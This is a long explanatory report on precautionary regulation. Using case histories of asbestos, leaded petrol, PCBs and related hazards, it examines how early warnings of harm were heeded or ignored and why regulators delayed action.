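# Early warnings heeded and ignored: what the record of precautionary regulation shows

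## What counts as an early warning, and what counts as a regulatory error?

Precautionary regulation is government action against a suspected hazard before science has established that the hazard is real. It can be a ban, an exposure limit, a warning label, or an approval rule that keeps a product off the market until its maker has tested it. It is needed because evidence of harm tends to come in pieces. A factory inspector may notice sick workers decades before anyone counts the deaths, or one laboratory may find tumours in rats and a second may not. In the meantime, governments have to decide whether to act on the evidence they have and risk restricting a harmless product, or wait for more and risk leaving people exposed to a harmful one.

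Since the hazard is either real or not, and the regulator either acts in time or does not, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Regulator acts in time | Regulator does not act, or acts too late |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard is real | Justified action: cholera and the Broad Street pump | False negative: asbestos |
| Hazard is not real | False positive: saccharin | Justified restraint: coffee and pancreatic cancer |

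The cholera case is the opening example in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow found that nearly all of 83 people who had just died of cholera around Golden Square had drunk from one pump in Broad Street. He recommended putting the pump out of use, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. The two examples in the bottom row come from *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013). Regulators acted on a suspicion that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer, but later evidence cleared it. A claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer never led to any regulation.

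A false negative is a real hazard that regulators left alone or acted on too late. A false positive is a regulated activity that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not pose the suspected risk (the formal criteria need separate discussion). An unregulated alarm is a public or scientific scare, such as the one over coffee, that never led to binding government action. An unresolved case is a suspected hazard for which the evidence does not yet settle whether the harm is real.

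In statistics, a test starts from the assumption that two things are unconnected. Finding a link that does not exist is a false positive, or type I error, and missing a link that does exist is a false negative, or type II error. Scientists guard harder against false positives because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, a false finding distorts the stock of knowledge for a long time, while a missed one only slows its growth. This preference is sensible in a laboratory, but a regulator who waits until the evidence satisfies scientists adopts it too, perhaps without noticing, and so leaves more real hazards unregulated.

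Justified action is the hardest of the four outcomes to recognise. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, point out that when a precaution succeeds, the harm does not occur, but it might not have occurred without the precaution either. Even at Broad Street, the outbreak was already declining when the pump handle was removed.

### Early warning, warning lag and latency

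An early warning is the first credible scientific or practical evidence that a product or activity may cause serious harm. Practical evidence counts because people who work near a hazard may notice it before researchers study it. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, wrote in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured people in rooms where it hung in the air, and that a medical inspector had examined the particles under a microscope and found them sharp and jagged. The European Environment Agency treats this as the start of the history of asbestos warnings, although the evidence consisted only of workplace observations and one microscopic examination.

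"Credible" is hard to define. If it meant "accepted by most experts", it would exclude Snow's warning about cholera. He published his theory that contaminated water spread the disease in 1849, but the Royal College of Physicians called it "untenable", and most authorities blamed bad air. Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884. But almost any product would have had an early warning if it were enough that somebody worried. The European Commission took a middle position in 2000, saying that regulators should take account of a scientific minority's view if the minority has a recognised reputation. This is reasonable for disputes among scientists, but it might not have helped a factory inspector who raised a concern.

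The date of a first warning is therefore debatable. The European Environment Agency dates the first warning about CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but concedes that earlier signs could arguably count.

The warning lag is the time between the first credible warning and effective action to reduce the harm. For asbestos in Britain, it was a hundred years from Deane's report to the government's decision in 1998 to ban white asbestos. The length can change greatly with the choice of endpoints, so a lag quoted without them is almost meaningless. Snow's lag was five years if counted from his pamphlet, or one day if counted from his recommendation. For an industrial material, the end date could be the year of a factory dust limit, a partial ban or a complete ban.

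Latency is the delay between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of harm. It was hours for cholera and is decades for asbestos. It is a property of the disease, unlike the warning lag, which depends on what people do. The two are easy to confuse because a long latency tends to lengthen the lag, since the victims who would convince a doubter are not yet ill. Long latency also means that harm continues long after regulators act. The agency's report includes a 1999 estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 future asbestos cancers in western Europe over 35 years, all from past exposure and so beyond the reach of any ban. As the European Commission observes, a regulator can reduce a delayed risk only at the time of exposure, when the least harm is visible.

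### Where the precautionary principle came from

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before harm is scientifically established. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994) traces its roots to a German idea from the 1930s of good household management, understood as a partnership between the individual, the economy and the state. Its legal origins are more certain. In the 1970s, German scientists and officials were trying to explain why forests were dying, with air pollution among the possible causes, and Germany's Clean Air Act of 1974 contained the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of foresight.

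*Vorsorge*, the German precautionary principle, went beyond the duty of danger prevention, which required the state to prevent damage that was foreseeable with reasonable probability. According to *Precautionary principle*, a page by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, *Vorsorge* allows the state to act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever is causing the risk must then refute them. The principle covered more than bans. A 1985 government report on the Act also listed research, monitoring and a rule that the costs of prevention should not be out of proportion to the benefits.

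The idea then spread abroad in weaker and stronger forms. The UN's World Charter for Nature first recognised it internationally in 1982. The charter's wording, quoted in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is strict. Where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". Ministers of the North Sea countries agreed in 1987 that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear" evidence of a causal link. In 1990 they pledged to act on persistent toxic substances even with no scientific evidence to prove a causal link.

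The best-known text, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is milder than either. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures.

European law took up the principle in the same year. The Maastricht Treaty based the Community's environmental policy on it, in a provision that is now Article 191 of the present treaty, but did not define the term, so judges and officials had to. In 1998 the Court of Justice, ruling on the ban on British beef exports during the mad cow crisis, held that EU institutions may protect health without waiting for the reality and seriousness of a risk to become fully apparent. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is still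 the main guide to the principle's use in the EU. Under it, officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have the science evaluated as completely as possible. Any action they then take must be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, and open to review when new data arrive. They should not aim at zero risk, and the Commission accepts that not acting may sometimes be the right response.

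International law still recognizes the precautionary principle. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states may not cite the absence of absolute scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction on climate change, according to *Climate*, a summary by the UN information service UNRIC.

### Three versions, and one invented solvent

People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different rules in mind. One scholar had catalogued 19 interpretations by 1999. Wiener and Rogers reduce them to three, which differ in what they require.

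The weakest version of the precautionary principle says that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration is the standard example. A government that follows this rule cannot delay because harm is unproven, but it can still delay for any other reason, including cost. Wiener and Rogers object that decisions are always uncertain and that the rule does not indicate which action to take.

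The second version is that uncertainty justifies action. Its usual source is a statement that some 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. Under that statement, "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity raises threats of harm, even if cause and effect are not fully established. Unlike the first version, it doesn't require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

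Under the third version the proponent must prove safety, and the activity stays forbidden until then. The Wingspread statement also places the burden of proof on the proponent, so it belongs partly to the second version and partly to the third. The EU already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives this way, requiring approval before sale. For other products it allows the burden to shift only case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, not with absolute certainty as critics often suppose, and that the debate should be about where to set that threshold. Even established approval regimes are still disputed. The UN Special Procedures (2026), independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, wrote to the EU in October 2026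 with concerns that proposed changes to its pesticide and biocide rules would harm health and the environment.

Suppose that factories have used a degreasing solvent, call it K-40, for five years. One study has found liver tumours in rats at high doses. A survey of 200 exposed workers has found nothing, but any cancer it caused in people would take about twenty years to show. The only substitute costs more and catches fire more easily.

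Under the first version, the maker cannot defend K-40 merely by saying that the danger is unproven. The regulator may restrict K-40 but does not have to, and could leave it alone because the substitute is expensive and flammable.

Under the second version, the threat of harm raised by the rat study means that some measure has to follow, perhaps compulsory ventilation and a limit on workers' exposure. The rule does not specify which measure to take or how strict it should be. K-40 probably stays on sale with conditions.

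Under the third version K-40 comes off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the standard of proof. If a second, better animal study will do, K-40 could be back in a few years. If the maker must show no extra cancers among workers already exposed, the ban will last about two decades, and factories will spend them using the flammable substitute. (Sunstein's objection that strict precaution forbids every option, doing nothing included, starts from substitutes like this one.)

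Without the rat study, the versions differ even more. The first two would not apply, because there would be no sign of a threat. An approval regime of the third kind would still keep a new solvent off the market, because nobody has tested it yet.

### Wrong in hindsight, or unreasonable at the time

Placing a decision in the two-by-two table requires knowing the outcome, which the regulator did not know when deciding. "Error" can therefore mean either that a decision turned out to be wrong or that it was unreasonable given the evidence at the time, and each can happen without the other.

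Suppose the regulator puts the chance that K-40 causes cancer in people at one in ten, and orders ventilation, which is cheap. Twenty years later, evidence shows that K-40 does not cause cancer. The order was a false positive, but it was still a good decision, just as insuring a house is sensible even if it never burns down. A regulator who treated ten unrelated solvents this way, each with the same one-in-ten chance, should expect about nine false positives and one averted cancer problem. Anyone who counted only the outcomes would report a 90 per cent error rate. Whether the policy was sound depends on the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is expected to do more good than waiting. That threshold could be very low when the precaution is cheap ventilation and the possible harm is cancer.

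Luck can also make a negligent regulator look right. If a regulator files the rat study without reading it and the solvent later proves harmless, the case goes in the cell for justified restraint.

Snow's case shows this reasoning most clearly. The European Environment Agency notes that if he had been wrong about the pump, removing its handle would have angered and inconvenienced some residents. Removing it was therefore reasonable before anyone knew he was right. The physicians who had rejected his theory are harder to judge. They were wrong, but Snow could not explain how the water caused disease, and his comparison of two South London water companies, one supplying clean water and the other water polluted with sewage, was still incomplete when the epidemic reached Golden Square.

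The agency asked for its case histories to be judged by "the spirit of the times" and not with "the luxury of hindsight". That is the right standard for blame, but it is hard to apply because the evidence of the day includes what officials could have learned had they looked. This report uses "false negative" and "false positive" only for errors judged in hindsight, and "unreasonable" for decisions that the evidence of their day could not support. Asbestos is beyond dispute a false negative, but it is harder to establish the year in which leaving it alone became unreasonable. The year 1898 may be too early, because the evidence then was one inspector's report and a microscopic examination.

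## Why did asbestos and leaded petrol outlast their warnings by decades?

Asbestos and leaded petrol are the standard examples of false negatives. Historians know a great deal about both, partly because lawsuits against the manufacturers made company files public. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, and *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, cover them at length in the *Late lessons from early warnings* volumes. Neither chapter is by neutral observers. David Gee had visited asbestos factories as a trade union safety adviser, and the lead industry had attacked Herbert Needleman's research, so the chapters' dates and figures deserve more trust than their judgements of motive.

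### Asbestos before the cancers, 1898 to 1931

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining of the white variety, chrysotile, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred products from it. Blue and brown asbestos followed.

Lucy Deane also explained in her 1898 report why the danger would be hard to prove. Every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, she wrote, and only comparative statistics of deaths or health could settle the matter, which she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people from one workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of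 industrial diseases, and nobody checked the man's claim about his nine coworkers.

In 1906 a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to capture the dust at its source, a remedy that did not require anyone to give up asbestos. British officials pressed for exhaust ventilation after experiments on rats in 1911, but their inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to go further. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They may have acted before regulators because they could refuse cover on the suspicion of a loss alone.

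More deaths and case reports in the 1920s led the British government to commission a proper survey. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector who specialised in dust, examined 363 asbestos workers for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. About a quarter had it, ranging from none of those with less than four years in the job to 66 per cent of those with twenty years or more. Such a steep rise with length of service is hard to explain by anything except the work. The true rates were probably higher, because the survey covered only current employees and so missed anyone who had left through illness, the same difficulty Deane had described.

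The survey came out in 1930, which is a much more defensible date than 1898 for when failing to regulate asbestos became unreasonable. Britain's 1931 rules on dust control, medical checks and compensation were the first in the world, but they applied only to parts of the manufacturing process. They left out the people who installed and handled the finished material, whose exposure was often worse. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968.

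### The cancer evidence, 1932 to 1965

Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. Germany accepted the link and made the cancer a compensable disease in 1943. The decisive British study began in 1953, when Turner Brothers, which ran a large asbestos factory in Rochdale, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to examine deaths among its workers. He found that those with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

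Scientists still did not know whether the cleaner factories of the 1950s were dangerous. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear, and few people had worked that long under the new conditions alone. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". By the time the effects of current dust levels are known, the levels have fallen again, and a manufacturer can once more say that the bad results reflect past conditions. Smoking also made the evidence harder to interpret. Later research found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five and smoking alone by ten, while the two together multiplied it by more than fifty.

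Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was harder to explain away because it is normally rare. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and colleagues in South Africa reported 47 cases and traced earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Some victims had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, which took about 40 years to appear.

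Two studies then persuaded most experts that asbestos was the cause. In New York, Irving Selikoff used a union's records after a company refused him its own. Of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. In London, Molly Newhouse reviewed hospital records of 76 mesothelioma cases. Over half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory.

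At the conference in October 1964 where Selikoff and Newhouse presented these results, a study of the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the hazard there might have disappeared. Three years later *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. The argument had some basis, since asbestos did slow fires and line brakes, but it assumed that nothing could replace asbestos, and the journal offered little evidence for that. Many American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes for most other uses were available by the 1970s.

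### Dust limits, bans and the American courts

Britain's next rules, in 1969, set a factory limit of two million fibres per cubic metre of air, which took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. The inquiry reported in 1979 and recommended banning blue asbestos and sprayed insulation, both of which industry had already largely abandoned. The government carried out the inquiry's proposals after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos plant for a few months.

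France banned all asbestos in 1997. Britain followed in 1998 and the EU in 1999, with a deadline of 2005 for member states. Canada, a major exporter, challenged the bans at the World Trade Organization, arguing among other things that countries could use asbestos safely under controls. The WTO's appeal body rejected this argument in 2001 because nobody had demonstrated that controlled use worked. It also held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists.

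The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in 1991. The law then required the agency to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the court held that the agency had not shown that a ban met this requirement. Congress removed the requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use. The rule prohibits its import and use for making chlorine, and also covers certain gaskets and brakes (EPA, 2024).

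By then eight American chlorine plants still relied on asbestos, while the rest of the industry made two-thirds of the country's chlorine without it (EHS Today, *EPA Bans Last Form of Asbestos*). Companies nevertheless have up to 12 years to stop using it. The EPA had first proposed two years, and the chemical industry had lobbied for 15, FindLaw reports. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the ban. It dropped the plan in July after an outcry (Phillis and St. John, 2025, *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*).

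The rule survived its court challenge on 19 November 2026. Industry groups had argued that the ban went too far, while a union, firefighters and health organisations had argued that it left too much out. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the same court that had struck down the 1989 ban dismissed every petition because none of the parties had properly shown that the rule injured them. The court did not consider whether the ban was justified. It noted that another of its panels had struck down a similar EPA rule on the merits earlier in the year, so a future asbestos rule may not survive a challenge.

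One firefighters' union local cited federal data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the general rate. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the court considered even this too conjectural to count as an injury, and that the rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

### Leaded petrol: a public debate before most of the exposure

American officials, scientists and companies argued publicly about the danger of leaded petrol before most of the exposure had happened. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", the premature ignition of fuel. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. When the service's head, the Surgeon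 General, asked about the risk, Midgley replied that the company had given it serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

Alcohol also prevented knock. Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised how cleanly it burned. Its drawback was its price, which he put at two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste. Some other substitutes were hazardous. London's buses tried a blend of alcohol and benzene in 1919, and benzene turned out to cause cancer. Once General Motors had invested in lead, Midgley and his employer maintained that there was no alternative.

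In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 more developed severe neurological symptoms. At least six workers had already died at two other plants. New York banned leaded petrol. Almost at once the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that it said showed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the work, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, had the right to approve the drafts. The dean of Harvard Medical School was among those who objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

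The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Industry representatives argued that the fuel was essential to American progress, that all innovation carried risk, and that careless workers had caused the factory deaths. Robert Kehoe, the industry's toxicologist, said there was no evidence of harm to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be almost universal before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control a whole country the way one controls a factory. Several doctors wanted sales to stop until industry had shown the fuel to be safe.

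The meeting lasted less than seven hours and barely touched on alternatives. Ethyl suspended sales while an expert committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, as long as regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also said that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that "this investigation must not be allowed to lapse".

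The committee's conclusion was defensible on its evidence, and temporary approval backed by a serious study would have been a reasonable policy. In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a limit on the additive, which Ethyl readily accepted, but the Service then failed to carry out the long-term research. Industry paid for all the studies of the additive over the next 40 years. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, puts leaded fuel's share of American petrol at 90 per cent between 1930 and 1976.

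### Kehoe's position, and the measurements that undid it

Kehoe became the dominant authority on lead, directing a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had founded with a gift of $130,000. He argued that lead occurs in soil, food and everybody's body, so some of it must be normal, and that the body excretes about as much as it takes in. In his view, illness began only above a threshold, with recognisable symptoms. Since nobody had shown such illness in the general public, he concluded that there was no reason to restrict the fuel.

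Kehoe's evidence that lead in the body was normal was weak from the start. He compared men who handled the lead additive with other men in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it could not be doing much damage. Critics pointed out that the second group was breathing lead too. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in the residents' food, utensils and excreta, and treated that as the natural level. Asking for evidence of harm is ordinary scientific caution, but the companies that profited from the fuel controlled nearly all the research, so the people he asked for proof had no money to produce it.

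The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes. He had found stray lead everywhere and learned to keep it out of his samples. He and his colleagues took the same care when they measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and cores of Greenland ice, whose layers could be dated. They concluded that modern people carried far more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. (Needleman and Gee give the ratio as 600 to one in one passage and 100 to one in another.) In his 1965 paper, Patterson proposed the word "typical" for the levels that Kehoe called normal, and kept "natural" for those that existed before industry.

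Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. The paper removed Kehoe's main reason for thinking ordinary lead levels harmless, though it did not show that they made anybody ill. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) treats Kehoe as a representative of the industrial outlook and Patterson as a representative of the public health outlook. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

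In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues published a study of lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and reported an average loss of about five IQ points. Industry called the effect small. It may be small for one child, but a five-point drop in a whole population's average roughly doubles the number of severely disabled children and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones.

### How lead came out of petrol

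The American phase-out began before Needleman's study. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new air pollution limits, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The EPA's medical officers feared that somebody would invent a converter that tolerated lead, so in 1973 the agency also ordered a gradual reduction on health grounds. It estimated that the change would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry claimed a million in an advertisement. A court set the order aside, but a second ruling restored it in 1976. The judges said that regulation under a precautionary law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

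Americans' blood lead levels fell quickly as refiners used less lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. The average child's blood contained 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

Japan was the first country to regulate lead in petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Germany cut the permitted level in two steps, in 1972 and 1976, with no significant cost to its economy. Britain, home to Europe's largest lead additive plant, moved more slowly. In 1983 a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol. The government accepted within half an hour, with an election approaching and a public campaign at its height. Germany supported the idea because it wanted catalytic converters to save its forests. The resulting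 European directive of 1985 made unleaded petrol available everywhere in the Community by 1989.

Leaded petrol lasted longer in poorer countries. It emerged in 2010 that the British manufacturer Octel had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the lead additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

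### What the harm adds up to

Deaths from mesothelioma are fairly easy to count because asbestos causes most of them. Lung cancer deaths are harder to count because researchers have to estimate how many would have occurred without asbestos, mostly from smoking. Britain's Health and Safety Commission put the combined total at about 3,000 deaths a year in the mid-1990s. FindLaw gives more than 40,000 asbestos deaths a year for the United States, and the World Health Organization estimates more than 200,000 a year worldwide from exposure at work.

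These figures measure the total harm from asbestos, which is larger than the harm from delay. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated the harm from delay separately. It found that banning asbestos in 1965, when experts had already accepted the mesothelioma evidence, instead of in 1993 would have spared 34,000 people and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims in all between 1969 and 2030, so on this estimate the delay accounts for nearly two-thirds of them. Gee and Greenberg also value the deaths then expected in Europe at €400 billion. They multiply 400,000 deaths by €1 million each, so the total would change in proportion to the value assigned to a life.

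Estimates of the harm from lead start from the relation between blood lead and IQ. A pooled analysis of seven long-term studies found that children lost about six IQ points as their blood lead rose from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and fewer as it rose from 10 to 20. Economists convert these points into lifetime earnings. A 2002 calculation valued the fall in American children's lead levels at $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, combined blood surveys with records of petrol use. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or between two and three per person.

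The largest estimates of harm cover lead from every source, including paint, soil and cookware. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, estimated that in 2019 young children lost 765 million IQ points and 5.5 million adults (range 2.3 to 8.3 million) died of heart disease because of lead. Hardly any country still sold leaded petrol by then, so not all of this harm can be attributed to the 1925 decision.

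### Four causes of delay, and a fifth

Latency explains much of the delay over asbestos but little of the delay over lead, because blood lead responds to exposure within a few years at most, as the American figures showed. Lead's harm was hard to notice because no parent or doctor can see a loss of five IQ points in a single child. In both cases only organised measurement could have revealed the harm early, and governments did not organise it. In 1898 Deane had named the statistics she needed, and the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* judges that monitoring asbestos workers' health was well within the abilities of the time.

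Producers' control of research mattered enormously for lead, but it cannot be essential to a long delay, because producers had much less control over research on asbestos. The British government ran the 1930 survey itself, and Selikoff and Newhouse worked independently of the industry. Britain still took more than thirty years after their findings to ban asbestos.

Partial rules gave officials in both countries reason to think they had dealt with the problem. The 1931 asbestos regulations protected some factory workers but not insulation workers, and the 1926 limit on the lead additive removed the pressure for the regulations the expert committee had requested. It is hard to say whether such rules did more harm than good. Without the 1931 regulations, some workers would have breathed more dust, and a total ban was not an option.

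The burden of proof seems to have done more to decide the timing, and two American court cases come close to testing this. In 1976 the EPA won a case on lead, three years before Needleman published his study. In 1991 it lost one on asbestos, although the evidence that asbestos kills was overwhelming by then, and stronger than the evidence on lead had been in 1976. But the law on lead let the agency act before it had proof, while the law on asbestos required it to show that no milder rule would be enough.

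Even so, the burden of proof may explain less of the delay than it seems to, because regulators often acted after the product had become easier to give up. General Motors had sold its stake in Ethyl eight years before it announced the catalytic converters. British officials proposed a ban on blue asbestos after industry had withdrawn it, and in 1982 they set the "action level" for lead in blood at a figure the vast majority of people already met.

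## What delayed action on PCBs, benzene and diethylstilbestrol?

Latency, weak monitoring and the burden of proof also slowed action on PCBs, benzene and diethylstilbestrol (DES), but each had its own problem too. The early warnings about PCBs, a family of industrial oils, concerned factory workers, while the larger harm turned out to be in the environment. Experts, companies and courts disagreed for decades about what level of exposure to the solvent benzene was safe, though hardly anyone doubted that it was poisonous. Doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and continued for 18 years after a trial found that it did not work.

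The fullest accounts are again chapters of the *Late lessons* report: *PCBs and the precautionary principle* (Koppe and Keys, 2001), *Benzene* (Infante) and *The DES story* (Ibarreta and Swan, 2001). Peter Infante is partly defending his own work, since the European Environment Agency discloses that he led the first cohort study of benzene workers and then spent many years at the American workplace safety agency.

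### PCBs: a warning about workers

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) went into mass production in 1929. They insulate well, resist heat and are less flammable than the materials they replaced, so they made electrical equipment smaller and apparently safer. Manufacturers later added them to sealants, paints, plastics and carbonless copy paper. By 1988 the world had made about 1.5 million tonnes, not counting the Soviet Union and China.

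In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York developed chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease, after handling PCBs and related chemicals called chlorinated naphthalenes. Three workers died, and autopsies on two of them revealed severe liver damage. The company asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate, and in 1937 he told a meeting of manufacturers and health officials that his test rats had suffered severe liver damage too. Monsanto, the American producer of PCBs, and the US Public Health Service both attended. Drinker published his results, but policymakers took little notice.

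Koppe and Keys argue that precaution at that point would have prevented the contamination that followed. That claim seems too strong. The evidence showed a hazard inside factories, and the naphthalenes may have caused some of the illness. A sensible official would have ordered ventilation, protective clothing and medical checks. PCBs would still have gone into transformers and paint, and from there into rivers and the sea. Only a ban would have prevented that, and a ban on a fire-resistant insulator would have been hard to justify if cleaner factories could protect the workers.

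Customers bought PCBs for their stability, which was also the clue to the larger harm. A compound that lasts for decades in a hot transformer is likely to last in mud too. The European Environment Agency's editors think officials could have deduced from the start that any problem PCBs caused would last many years. But according to WHO's *PCBs* (2000), nobody recognised until 1966 that PCBs had spread through the environment.

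Søren Jensen was studying the pesticide DDT when he found, by accident, unknown molecules in the muscle of Swedish white-tailed sea eagles. The eagles contained much more of the substance than fish from the same areas, so it was evidently persisting in living tissue and building up along the food chain. Boiling it in concentrated sulphuric acid had no effect. Jensen took two more years to identify the molecules as PCBs, and in 1969 he reported high concentrations in much of the Baltic's wildlife. Infertility was also spreading among Baltic seals, affecting nearly 80 per cent of females by the 1970s. Damage to their wombs was associated with high levels of pollutants, particularly PCBs, although the seals also contained a lot of DDT.

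In 1968 about 1,800 people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs, which had apparently leaked from a heating pipe at the factory. The victims of *Yusho*, or rice oil disease, had acne-like sores all over their bodies, and their symptoms took more than ten years to decline. Of 11 babies born to poisoned mothers, two were stillborn. Scientists debated whether the PCBs themselves or the products of heating them had done the damage. The question mattered scientifically, but it had little bearing on whether to allow PCBs in food factories.

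Monsanto publicly denied that PCBs were highly toxic and said the source of the residues in marine life was unknown. Its internal plan of 1969 conceded that the problem covered the whole of the United States and Canada and parts of Europe. The plan ruled out stopping production because profits would cease and the company would appear to admit guilt. (Koppe and Keys take these documents from a 1998 exposé, to which the companies published replies.)

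In 1971 Monsanto stopped selling the PCB mixtures that contained the most chlorine, on the theory that PCBs with fewer chlorine atoms were less toxic. But the effects of the 209 possible PCBs also depend on where the chlorine atoms sit. Some PCBs are flat enough to bind to the same receptor as dioxin and act on cells as it does. In others, bulky chlorine atoms twist the molecule so that it can't bind to that receptor, but it can still disturb enzymes in other ways.

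Animals also tend to retain some of the more toxic forms, so the PCBs in a fish differ from the original commercial mixture. Mink that ate contaminated fish from the Great Lakes suffered about as much liver and reproductive damage as mink fed three times the quantity of a commercial PCB. Tests on commercial PCBs therefore understated the danger of the PCBs in food.

Sweden banned "open" uses of PCBs, such as paint and sealants, in 1972, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, required its members to ban new open uses the following year. "Closed" uses such as transformers continued, probably because replacing them was difficult and expensive. The US Congress devoted a section of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to PCBs, and American production ended in 1979. Some eastern European countries continued production until the mid-1980s.

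In 1979 contaminated rice oil caused another mass poisoning, this time of 2,000 people in Taiwan. A quarter of the children born to poisoned mothers died before the age of four. The effects of everyday exposure are less certain. Eleven-year-olds who had been more exposed before birth, because their mothers ate Lake Michigan fish, had lower IQ scores and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. A Dutch study of 400 mothers and infants found neurological effects at 18 months that had disappeared by 42 months, although some differences in attention remained.

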